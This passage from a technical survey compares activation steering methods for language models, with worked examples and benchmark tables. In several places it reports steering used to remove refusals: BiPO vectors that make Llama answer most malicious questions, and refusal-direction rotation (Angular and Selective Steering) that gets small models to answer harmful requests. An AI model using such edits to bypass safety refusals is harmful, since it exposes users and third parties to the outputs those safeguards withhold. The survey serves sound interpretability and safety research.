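Nguyen and colleagues suggest that rotation sometimes wins because COAST's steps are too large to find the minimum exactly. The damage measure may also not capture much of what the benchmarks test. The main evidence for the measure is its correlation with accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B, mentioned earlier, which was below −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks but could come from differences in steering strength alone. Qwen2.5-14B is also the only model where COAST did worse than rotation on both measures. The correlation therefore supports using the measure to detect oversteering, but is weak evidence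 that it can be used to choose the better of two edits with the same effect.

### Effect on outputs and size in ordinary use

The Fisher matrix measures how much an edit changes the model's predictions, while the second moment measures how large activations usually are in each direction. The two can differ because activations may be large in a direction that later layers hardly use, or small in one to which the output is very sensitive.

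Suppose the Fisher matrix from the worked example still has 4 and 1 on the diagonal, but the second moment has 1 and 4. For the same required effect, $u_1 + u_2 = 1$, minimising the penalty weighted by the second moment gives the edit $(0.8, 0.2)$. Its Fisher penalty is 1.3, more than twice that of the shortest edit and more than three times the minimum. Weighting by the wrong matrix can therefore be worse than not weighting at all.

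A more basic objection to the second moment is that it makes COAST favour edits that move activations outside their usual range. Suppose activations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The penalty for an edit of length 5 is 100 times as large in the first direction, even though the edit stays well within the usual range there. In the second direction, the same edit moves the activation by five standard deviations, to values the model almost never encounters. Favouring the second direction is sensible if later layers respond little to it, but the formula doesn't measure their response.

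The second moment also includes the average activation. An entry that is always 10 has a second moment of 100 and a variance of 0, so COAST heavily penalizes changing it even though it never varies.

The second moment takes little compute because researchers estimate it once per layer and can use it for every prompt. The Fisher matrix depends on the current probabilities, so it changes with every token, and the version described so far exists only at the output layer.

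### FishBack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the Fisher matrix to the middle layers, where most steering takes place. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the final activation responds to each entry of an earlier one, a small edit $u$ at the earlier layer changes the final activation by about $Ju$. Substituting this into the quadratic cost gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top G u, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

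Suppose the final layer is equally sensitive to both entries, so $F$ is the identity, and the layers in between double the first entry and leave the second unchanged. Then $G$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, as in the worked example. If a probe on the final activation reads the concept in the direction $\beta$, the corresponding direction at the earlier layer is $q = J^\top \beta$. The formula above, with $G$ in place of $F$, gives the least disturbing edit.

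Any other edit with the same effect has a penalty that is larger by exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top G e$, where $e$ is its difference from the best edit. In the worked example, $(0.5, 0.5)$ differs from $(0.2, 0.8)$ by $(0.3, -0.3)$, which raises the penalty by 0.225, from 0.4 to 0.625. Errors in directions that hardly affect the output therefore add little to the penalty, which helps explain why simple steering vectors often work acceptably.

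Dual steering is the special case at the last layer, where there are no later layers and $G = F$. Wang and colleagues use the same assumption as Park and colleagues to show that, for small edits only, minimising the full divergence also minimises the off-target part. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also derives the penalty on a direction from its effect on output behaviour, but approximates it with a trained encoder.

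#### How uneven real models are

In GPT-2 small, the matrix $G$ is far from the identity. Its weight is concentrated in the equivalent of about 18 of 768 directions at layer 3 and about 131 at layer 11. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the figure is 3 to 6 of 4,096. The approximation used for these two larger models keeps only 50 directions, so their figures could not have exceeded 50, but they are well below that limit.

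The approximation is necessary because calculating $J$ in full would take thousands of passes through the later layers for each prediction. Even so, FishBack needs the equivalent of roughly 340 partial forward passes to steer one next-token prediction, so it uses far more compute than COAST on long responses.

#### Testing it at matched effect

Wang and colleagues steered models towards three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", and measured off-target KL when each method had given the new form the same share of the probability. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. It covers all four tested layers of GPT-2 small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

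| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| FishBack without the Fisher weighting | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best of five methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The middle row is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the weighting. The sparsity penalties lack this kind of test. Still, CAA disturbed the output less than FishBack in about 30% of cases on each model.

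The comparisons also include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen3 8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of its targets, depending on the layer, while the unweighted version reached 23% to 36%. The ratio of 2.45 is therefore based on a minority of the cases.

The advantage largely disappeared at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through. Only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to $G$ being more even at these layers, which leaves less to gain from weighting.

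The edit they tested differs slightly from the optimal one in the formula. The optimal direction can be almost at right angles to $q$, so reaching the target would take very large steps. They therefore fixed the edit's cosine similarity with $q$ at 0.3 for GPT-2 small and 0.5 for the larger models, and used the Fisher solution only to choose the rest of the direction. In the two-entry example, a fixed similarity of 0.5 would give the edit $(-0.37, 1.37)$, which has a penalty of 1.20, almost twice that of the shortest edit. Fixing the similarity makes sense only when the optimal direction is far from $q$.

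The evidence is also limited to one predicted token and three grammatical changes. An edit in a middle layer can influence later predictions directly, because attention blocks at later positions use the edited activation. The matrix $G$ covers only the next token, so it omits this influence.

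## Training losses that preserve behaviour without a separate penalty

The penalties described so far require choosing or estimating a weight, a limit or a matrix. Some training losses instead include a standard of acceptable behaviour in the term that trains the steering effect. BiPO compares the steered model with the unsteered one, LinEAS moves activations towards those of chosen target text, and prompt imitation copies the activations of a model given an instruction.

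### BiPO

CAA takes its vector from activations at an answer letter, but the text a model then generates may not match that answer. In one example from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) appended the choice to keep a gold find secret and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and Llama 2 7B Chat still advised honesty. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), therefore trains the vector on complete responses. Each training example has a question, a response $y_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $y_O$ that shows the opposite.

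The loss comes from DPO, whose derivation starts with the KL-penalised reward objective and its tilted optimum, $Q^*(y) = P(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda} / Z$. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the remaining steps. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{Q^*(y)}{P(y)} + \lambda \ln Z$$

DPO assumes that people prefer $y_T$ to $y_O$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_T) - R(y_O))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The subtraction cancels $\ln Z$, which would require a sum over all possible texts. In BiPO, $P$ is the unsteered model and $Q_{dv}$ is the same model with $dv$ added to its activations:

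$$L(v) = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \ln \sigma\left( d\lambda \ln \frac{Q_{dv}(y_T)}{P(y_T)} - d\lambda \ln \frac{Q_{dv}(y_O)}{P(y_O)} \right) \right]$$

Here $d$ is BiPO's random sign, 1 or −1 at each step, so the same vector has to work in both directions.

Cao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and trained vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 13 of Mistral 7B. For power-seeking they used 642 pairs. GPT-4 rated the Llama model's power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the ratings averaged 1.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 without steering and 2.38 with the vector added. Another vector made the model answer 73% of malicious questions, while a CAA vector left the figure at 0%.

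### Why the comparison does not bound the KL divergence

BiPO is not guaranteed to limit the KL divergence that a vector can cause, even though the unsteered model appears in its loss and $\lambda$ was originally the weight on a KL penalty. The derivation assumes that $Q$ can be any distribution, but using a single vector at one layer severely restricts $Q$. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the equivalence with the KL-penalised objective can fail once the choice of models is restricted. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the two objectives have different optima whenever a condition behind the equivalence fails.

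To illustrate the problem with the miniature model, we take "France" as the target response and "Italy" as the opposite. $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss, which for one-token responses equals the change in the logit gap.

| Added vector | $\Delta$ | BiPO loss | Probability of "ruins" | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 4)$ | 2 | 0.598 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
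| $(-1, 1)$ | 2 | 0.598 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| $(-4, -2)$ | 2 | 0.598 | 0.67 | 1.15 |

All three vectors have the same loss, at both signs of $d$, although the last one makes "ruins" the most likely answer.

Hundreds of pairs with long responses constrain a real vector much more than this, but the loss still depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses in the data. If steering lowered the log-probability of the target response by 5 and that of the opposite response by 25, $\Delta$ would be 20, the same as if steering had raised the first by 20 and left the second unchanged. The loss also includes no prompts on which steering should do nothing.

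The loss also doesn't set a finite size for the effect. If a share $p$ of people preferred the target response, the loss on that pair would be lowest at $\lambda \Delta = \ln(p/(1-p))$. For $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, $\Delta$ would be about 22. In steering data the target response is always labelled as preferred, so $p = 1$ and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the vector's length. Cao and colleagues also used weight decay, which acts like a squared $\ell_2$ penalty, but with their settings it would shrink the power-seeking vector by at most about 4% over the training run.

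Preservation therefore has to be tested, and Cao and colleagues did so with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With four personality vectors at strengths of −1 and 1, Llama's accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% unsteered. This is good evidence that moderate steering preserves factual knowledge. The test didn't cover behaviours close to the target or strengths of ±2, which they use in their examples of strong steering.

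Cao and colleagues present another of their experiments as synergy between vectors, but it also suggests that a vector trained for one behaviour can strengthen related ones. Adding a wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking vector raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67. Adding a vector for accepting less honest and less harmless goals raised the hallucination score from 2.64 to 3.24.

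### RePS

Staying close to the unsteered model makes some steering goals harder to reach. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to programming questions, which an unsteered model would almost never do.

In BiPO, the unsteered probabilities are constants, so they affect only how soon the gradient fades. Suppose the unsteered model gives the steered response a log-probability 60 nats below its ordinary response. Once training has closed 40 nats of this gap, $\lambda\Delta = 4$ and the factor that scales the gradient is under 4% of its initial value, although the steered response is still 20 nats less likely than the ordinary one.

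Wu and colleagues' method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), removes the ratios. With $y^c$ for a response that includes the concept, $y$ for the ordinary response and $|y|$ for a response's length in tokens, the loss for adding a concept is $-\ln \sigma(\Delta^{+})$, where

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{k}{|y^c|} \ln Q_v(y^c) - \frac{1}{|y|} \ln Q_v(y), \qquad k = \max\big(\ln P(y) - \ln P(y^c),\; 1\big)$$

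The unsteered model still sets the weight $k$, but this encourages departures from its behaviour, because the loss rewards a steered response more heavily the less likely it was originally. In the example, $k = 60$. If both responses have the same length, raising the likelihood of the steered response counts 60 times as much as lowering that of the ordinary one, so training with this loss is close to training the vector only to predict the steered responses. This may be why Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarity between RePS vectors and vectors trained in that simpler way.

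For suppressing a concept, RePS removes the activation's component along $v$ if that component is positive, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(h \cdot v,\, 0)}{\lVert v \rVert_2^2}\, v$$

This edit removes an activation's positive component along $v$ and leaves activations without one unchanged. With $v = (0, 2)$, for example, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, while $(3, -4)$ stays the same. But when Wu and colleagues tested suppression, they instead added the vector with a negative strength, which changes every activation, including those this edit would leave unchanged.

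Adding a concept has no comparable protection, since the loss lowers the likelihood of the ordinary response. The answers stay on topic because of the training data, for which GPT-4o mini wrote steered responses that both follow the instruction and include the concept.

Wu and colleagues trained on 72 pairs per concept and tested on AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. The table compares prompting with single-layer steering vectors trained with three different losses. "Prediction" means training only to predict the steered responses.

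| Model and layer | Prompt | BiPO | Prediction | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | **0.756** |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | **0.731** | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | **1.075** | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | **1.072** | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | **1.486** | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | **1.547** | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

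RePS scores far higher than BiPO, but the comparison doesn't show that dropping the reference caused the gap, because RePS also normalises for length, weights the steered response and handles suppression differently. It also trains with randomly chosen steering strengths, between 2 and 20 on Gemma 2, while BiPO trained at a strength of 1. The prediction loss was also trained with random strengths, and RePS beats it by only 0.01 and 0.04 on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues used a single random seed, so those two gains may be noise.

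When used to suppress a concept, RePS scored 1.04 on Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.91 for the prediction loss and 1.30 for a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. But RePS outscored prompting when users told the model to ignore its instructions, scoring 0.87 on 20 rules about format and style, compared with 0.43 for the better of two prompts.

The ratings for instruction-following and fluency measure whether a steered response is still usable. They don't measure unrelated abilities or refusals of harmful requests. The steering strength in each case was the one that scored best overall on other instructions. At very high strengths, text steered with RePS vectors still broke down, though into fragments of phrases rather than repeated words.

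### Matching a target distribution

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, a method that works with activations instead of response probabilities. It takes two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and edits the activations of the first set until their distribution resembles that of the second. Each entry $z$ of an activation becomes $\omega z + b$, with its own trained $\omega$ and $b$.

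The loss measures the mismatch by optimal transport, the lowest cost of moving one set of values onto another. For a single entry, this means sorting the $n$ values in each set, pairing them in order and averaging the squared differences:

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big)^2$$

If an entry takes the values 1, 3 and 8 on toxic sentences and 2, 4 and 6 on non-toxic ones, the loss is $(1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2$. Both sets average 4, so a steering vector that shifts every value by the same amount cannot reduce the loss. Multiplying each toxic value by 0.54 and adding 1.85 reduces the loss to 0.15.

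LinEAS sums this cost over all entries and all chosen layers, and trains all the edits together. Training an edit at an early layer therefore also takes into account its effect on later layers. Lin-AcT, the method LinEAS builds on, uses the same kind of edit but fits each layer separately.

The loss draws edited activations towards values that the model produces on real text, which discourages extreme edits. However, it compares each entry separately. The activations $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ therefore match $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ perfectly, although the two entries rise together in the first set and move in opposite directions in the second. The edit also applies to every input, including history questions and recipes, and no term in the loss keeps activations on such text unchanged. The loss thus does not guarantee that the model keeps its ordinary abilities, which Rodríguez and colleagues tested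 with MMLU and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The toxicity column gives the share of responses to deliberately difficult prompts that a classifier marked as toxic.

| Model | Toxic responses (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 → 12.7 | 13.67 → 14.10 | 60.95 → 59.97 |
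| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4 → 4.0 | 14.79 → 15.46 | 53.03 → 52.22 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 → 12.1 | 8.49 → 8.38 | 48.31 → 48.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2 → 15.4 | 10.67 → 10.83 | 74.26 → 73.56 |

Lin-AcT had similar MMLU scores and left 13.9%, 7.8%, 11.1% and 16.0% of responses toxic. Training all layers together therefore made a clear difference only on Gemma.

#### What the sparsity term changed

The results in the table come from LinEAS without sparsity. In separate experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty that combines the $\ell_1$ norm with the group lasso:

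$$\gamma \sum_{\ell} \Big[ \lambda_1 \big( \lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_1 + \lVert b_\ell \rVert_1 \big) + \lambda_G \sqrt{d_\ell}\, \big( \lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_2 + \lVert b_\ell \rVert_2 \big) \Big]$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of entries at layer $\ell$. An entry with $\omega = 1$ and $b = 0$ is unedited, and the group terms can switch off all of a layer's scales or shifts. After each gradient step, the method applies the shrinkage formulas from the section on size penalties, which produce exact zeros without a cut-off.

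On Qwen 7B, raising $\gamma$ reduced the share of entries edited from nearly all to about 1%. Toxicity stayed about the same, while perplexity and MMLU improved. This comes close to the test missing from the sparsity papers discussed earlier. However, steering without sparsity had lowered this model's MMLU by only 0.7 points and raised its perplexity by only 0.16, so there was little to recover. The penalty also shrinks the edits that remain, so smaller edits may explain some of the improvement. Training time had a similar influence. Steering was weak after 100 steps, and the model had gradually lost ability by 10,000.

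Sparsity mattered less for combining edits. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a separate edit to Gemma 2 2B for each of several concepts, such as "night" and "football", then applied two edits in succession. Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of texts with Lin-AcT, 16% with LinEAS and 19% with LinEAS plus sparsity, so most of the gain came from LinEAS's joint training. With only one concept, Lin-AcT was more effective than LinEAS (82% compared with 73%).

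### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte take their target from the same model with an instruction in its prompt. The changes that an instruction causes vary from token to token, as noted earlier, and they are largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could turn towards or away from the trait. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore computes a separate strength for each token from its activation:

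$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Suppose $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -1$, $v = (0, 2)$ and $\alpha = 1$. At a token with activation $(3, 1)$, the strength is 2, so the activation becomes $(3, 5)$. At a token with activation $(0.5, 1)$, the strength is 0, so the activation does not change. PSR's gate can output exactly 0, unlike the sigmoid gates of MAT-Steer, so PSR leaves some activations unchanged by design. These are not guaranteed to include the activations on unrelated text, because the training data consist of successful examples of the trait.

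To make those data, Heyman and Vandeputte generate responses with the instruction in the prompt. They then train $w$, $b$ and $v$ to reproduce the changes in activations that the instruction causes, minimising the mean squared difference. One version edits a single layer and measures the differences at that layer and all later ones. Another jointly trains a gate and a vector for every layer. An extra term, opposite in effect to a sparsity penalty, stops the gate from closing everywhere by penalising it when its strengths over a response add up to less than 1.

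For personality traits, the researchers generated 1,000 responses per trait from 20 questions and 5 instructions, and kept those that judge models rated as both coherent and showing the trait. The table gives the average score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method's strength set so that its responses are as coherent as those from prompting. All the trained methods in the table imitate the prompt's activations.

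| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | **95.8** | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | **96.4** | **83.9** |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

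Setting a separate strength for each token helps considerably when only one layer is edited. When every layer is edited, it helps on one model, hurts on another and makes no real difference on the third. Most of the success of the best versions therefore comes from imitating the prompt at every layer. Wu and colleagues also learned a strength for each token and saw insignificant gains, though they trained on preferences rather than on a prompt's activations.

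On AxBench, the all-layer version with a strength per token scored 0.87 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. It scored higher because its responses expressed the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the responses also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Copying a prompt's activations also copies its side effects, and filtering the training responses removes only the faults that the judges look for. PSR can also reproduce the prompt's content only as far as one direction per layer can represent it. For example, a single vector trained for "multiple sections" can't represent the specific number in an instruction to write three sections. For several types of formatting instruction, training hardly reduced the mismatch.

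The formatting test with Gemma 2 9B gives the clearest comparison of how well copying activations and copying responses preserve behaviour. The all-layer version followed 71.3% of instructions when trained to match the prompt's activations and 71.9% when trained only to make the prompted responses likely. Its coherence scores were 95.1 and 82.3 respectively, compared with 96.6 for the unsteered model. Matching activations also gave higher coherence on the other three models, but it followed fewer instructions there, so weaker steering could be the reason. The coherence judge scored only responses to prompts where steering was meant to act, so these scores provide little evidence about knowledge, refusals or other behaviour that the instruction wasn't meant to change.

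## Limits on where, when and how far activations may move

A hard limit rules out some edits however much they would improve the intended effect, whereas a penalty can allow any side effect if that improvement is large enough. Most methods that use hard limits start from a ready-made steering vector, such as a difference between average activations. They restrict how far the vector moves an activation, which inputs it acts on, which of its components are kept or how long the steering lasts.

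### Rotation at constant length

Let $h$ be an activation and $d$ a steering direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Adding $2d$ to $h$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{1 + 4} = 2.24$, whose cosine similarity with $d$ is $2/2.24 = 0.894$. Rotating $h$ towards $d$ until it has the same cosine similarity with $d$ gives $0.447h + 0.894d$, which still has length 1.

The next block normalises the activation first, so it receives the same input in both cases. The effects differ once that block adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose the output has length 1 and is at right angles to both $h$ and $d$. Its cosine similarity with the new sum is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ after the rotation but only $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.41$ after the addition. Because the addition leaves a longer activation, it dilutes everything that later layers contribute at that position. Rotation avoids this but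 does not preserve the original content, since the share of $h$ in the normalised activation falls to 0.447 either way.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within one fixed plane. Its first axis, $b_1$, is a refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They compute this difference throughout the model and keep the version most similar to the others. The second axis, $b_2$, captures how the direction varies between layers. With $h_P$ for the part of the activation that lies in the plane, turning it to the angle $\theta$ gives

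$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert_2\, (\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

If the plane consists of the first two entries, the activation $(3, 4, 12)$ has an in-plane part of length 5. An angle of 0° gives $(5, 0, 12)$ and an angle of 90° gives $(0, 5, 12)$, and all three vectors have length 13. Because the in-plane part has length 5, no angle can move this activation by more than 10 or raise its cosine similarity with $b_1$ above $5/13 \approx 0.38$.

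Vu and Nguyen edit activations after the normalisation step, just before each attention and feedforward block. Nothing rescales the activations between the edit and the block, so a longer vector would enter the block at its full length. In an adaptive version, they rotate only activations with a positive component along $b_1$.

The basic version produced coherent text at every angle on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles on two models with 3 billion parameters. The adaptive version was steadier and mostly preserved accuracy on benchmarks of 100 questions each, although Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy between 160° and 280°.

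Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, later found larger side effects when they used Angular Steering to change truthfulness and three other behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 75.2% to 60.5%, while the behaviours changed less than with most other methods. Keeping the activation's length constant therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will retain its other abilities.

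Angular Steering's formula preserves the length of activations, because it replaces the in-plane part with another of equal length, and both are at right angles to the rest of the activation. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, mistakenly claim that the formula changes the length, and attribute the incoherent text to this. The two methods actually differ in how they rotate activations: Angular Steering rotates every activation *to* the angle $\theta$, while Selective Steering rotates it *by* $\theta$. With $\theta = 90°$, activations at 10° and 60° in the plane both end up at 90° under Angular Steering, and at 100° and 150° under Selective Steering. Angular Steering thus erases the difference in angle between activations, which might explain some of the incoherence.

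Selective Steering also leaves many layers unchanged, acting only on those where the average activations of the two classes have components of opposite sign along the steering direction. A layer with components of 3 and −2 would be steered, but one with components of 5 and 1 would not, even if the classes are easy to tell apart there.

Dang and Ngo tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters at rotation angles 10 degrees apart. With their method, Selective Steering, perplexity never exceeded their limit of 2, while with both versions of Angular Steering it often did, mainly on small models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Selective Steering made the model give harmful answers to 74% of 104 harmful requests, compared with 39% for adaptive and 13% for basic Angular Steering. Both the rotation and the choice of layers changed, so we can't tell from these results which of the two mattered.

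Rotation changes any feature that overlaps the plane, regardless of the activation's length. COAST, described earlier, generalises rotation by letting the activation leave the plane when doing so lowers the estimated damage.

### Staying in distribution

A rotated activation has a normal length but may still be a combination that the model never produces on real text. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, limit the edit by comparing it with natural examples. They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The *Mahalanobis distance* of an activation $x$ from this group is

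$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

This measures distance in standard deviations. A deviation of 5 counts as 0.5 in a direction where the group's standard deviation is 10, and as 5 where it is 1. The weighting is roughly the reverse of COAST's, which penalizes changes more heavily in directions where activations are usually large.

In-Distribution Steering (IDS) adds the steering vector with the largest strength that keeps the activation within a fixed radius of the group's mean. In a one-dimensional example, the activation is at 0, the group has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the radius is 1.5 and the steering vector is 1. Any strength from 0.5 to 3.5 puts the activation inside the radius, and IDS chooses 3.5, even though the most typical activation is at 2. If the group is normally distributed, fewer than 7% of its members lie beyond 3.5, so IDS steers to the edge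 of the group's natural range. An activation that starts at 5 gets a strength of −1.5, which weakens a behaviour that was already strong.

In more than one dimension, steering along the vector may never reach the permitted region. Suppose the activation is $(0, 3)$, the mean is $(2, 0)$, both standard deviations are 1 and the steering vector is $(1, 0)$. The closest that any steering strength can bring the activation to the mean is $(2, 3)$, which is three standard deviations away. IDS then moves the activation to that point, even though it lies at twice the permitted radius.

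Vogels and colleagues set the radius so that 95% of the natural examples fall within it. They first reduce the activations to the main directions of variation, which keep 40% of the variance, because distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The limit therefore doesn't apply to movement in the discarded directions. They steer only at layers where the steering vector classifies the examples well.

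The tests covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table averages their results on three tasks with free-form answers. Each score is the share of answers lacking the desired behaviour that steering corrected, and a negative score means that steering made the results worse. MERA, another adaptive method, uses a linear probe to set the steering strength.

| Method | Hallucination | Short-term reward | Refusal | Perplexity, all tasks |
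|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.25 | **0.52** | **0.86** | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.84 | **4.3** |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| MERA | **0.27** | 0.49 | −0.22 | 7.7 |

IDS is the only method that works on all three tasks without a large rise in perplexity, but its lead over CAA may come mostly from stronger steering. On Gemma 2 2B, IDS's average strength across layers and tokens was 0.21, 0.33 and 0.12 on the three tasks, compared with 0.08 for CAA at strength 1. The gap in strength was smallest on refusal, where CAA also did about as well as IDS. Tuning CAA's strength separately for each task would make the comparison fairer.

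IDS also cannot detect inputs that need no steering, so it moves the activations for a recipe or an arithmetic question towards the target group too. Perplexity on the steered tasks is a poor measure of the damage this does to the responses.

### Steering only some inputs

Gates like those of MAT-Steer can restrict steering to the inputs that need it. But a gate may stay shut when steering is needed, which leaves the unwanted behaviour uncorrected, or open when it isn't, which causes side effects without any benefit.

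A gate that decides when to steer can easily make more needless edits than misses. Suppose 1% of requests need steering, and the gate opens on 95% of those and on 2% of the others. Among 10,000 requests, it steers 95 that need it, misses 5, and steers 198 that don't need it. Making the gate less sensitive would reduce needless edits but increase misses, so the right setting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless edit.

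#### Gates for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compute a separate gate for every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, works with any edit $T$:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\, h + g(h)\, T(h), \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

If $T$ adds a vector of length 4, a gate of 0.9 reduces that length to 3.6 and a gate of 0.05 reduces it to 0.2. The researchers train the gate to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from a *control set* on which the model should behave as before. They use a third set, of wanted text, only to train $T$. When the target is narrow, the control set must be broader than the wanted text. Otherwise, a model steered towards refusing might also refuse harmless requests.

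Only whole sentences have labels, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the gate on each sentence's average activation and then apply it to individual tokens. This mismatch can cause both false positives and false negatives. They also trained the gate together with LinEAS. With LinEAS's loss alone, the gates stayed close to 1 everywhere, so the researchers added a penalty on changes to the control set's activations.

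An open gate still applies the whole steering vector. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates for each entry of the activation. The first keeps only entries whose values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted text. For each entry, *GAPS* computes the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps the entry if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

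The second gate fits one normal distribution to an entry's values on unwanted text and another to its values on other text. It steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted-text distribution. For example, if the means are 3 for toxic text and 1 for non-toxic text, and the standard deviations are equal, the gate steers the entry only when its value is above 2.

When the toxic and non-toxic values have unequal spreads, the second gate can open on the wrong side. Suppose the toxic values have a standard deviation of 2 and the non-toxic values 0.5. A value of −1 is then far more likely under the toxic distribution, even though it is further from the toxic mean than typical non-toxic values are. The gate opens, and steering at strength 1 pushes the value to −3, the kind of needless movement the gate was meant to prevent.

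The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations when Fereidouni and colleagues combined their gates with CAST, an older method whose gate for each token is either open or shut. Each row uses a fixed limit on lost capability.

| Gates | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST only | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST and first entry gate | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| CAST and second entry gate | 3.06 | 2.16 |
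| CAST and both entry gates | **2.14** | **2.12** |

With DSAS in place of CAST, the entry gates lowered Gemma's rate from 3.52% to 0.48%. These are large gains for gates that need no training. However, the checks for side effects used Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, whose text is easy to tell apart from toxic text. A frank medical question or a news report that quotes a slur would be a harder test of false detections.

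#### Gates for each prompt

COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the length of activations constant and moves them towards nearby wanted examples and away from nearby unwanted ones. Its gate depends on whether the prompt resembles these examples at all. At the last prompt token, the method scores how well the examples cover the activation. With $r$ for the share of held-out prompts from the same task that have better coverage, the gate is

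$$g = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - r}{1 - p}\right)$$

With $p = 0.9$, a prompt at $r = 0.8$ gets full steering, one at $r = 0.95$ gets half and one at $r = 1$ gets none. This setting weakens steering on about a tenth of the prompts that belong to the task, by half on average. The gate is computed at the last prompt token and stays fixed for the whole response, so an error there affects everything that follows.

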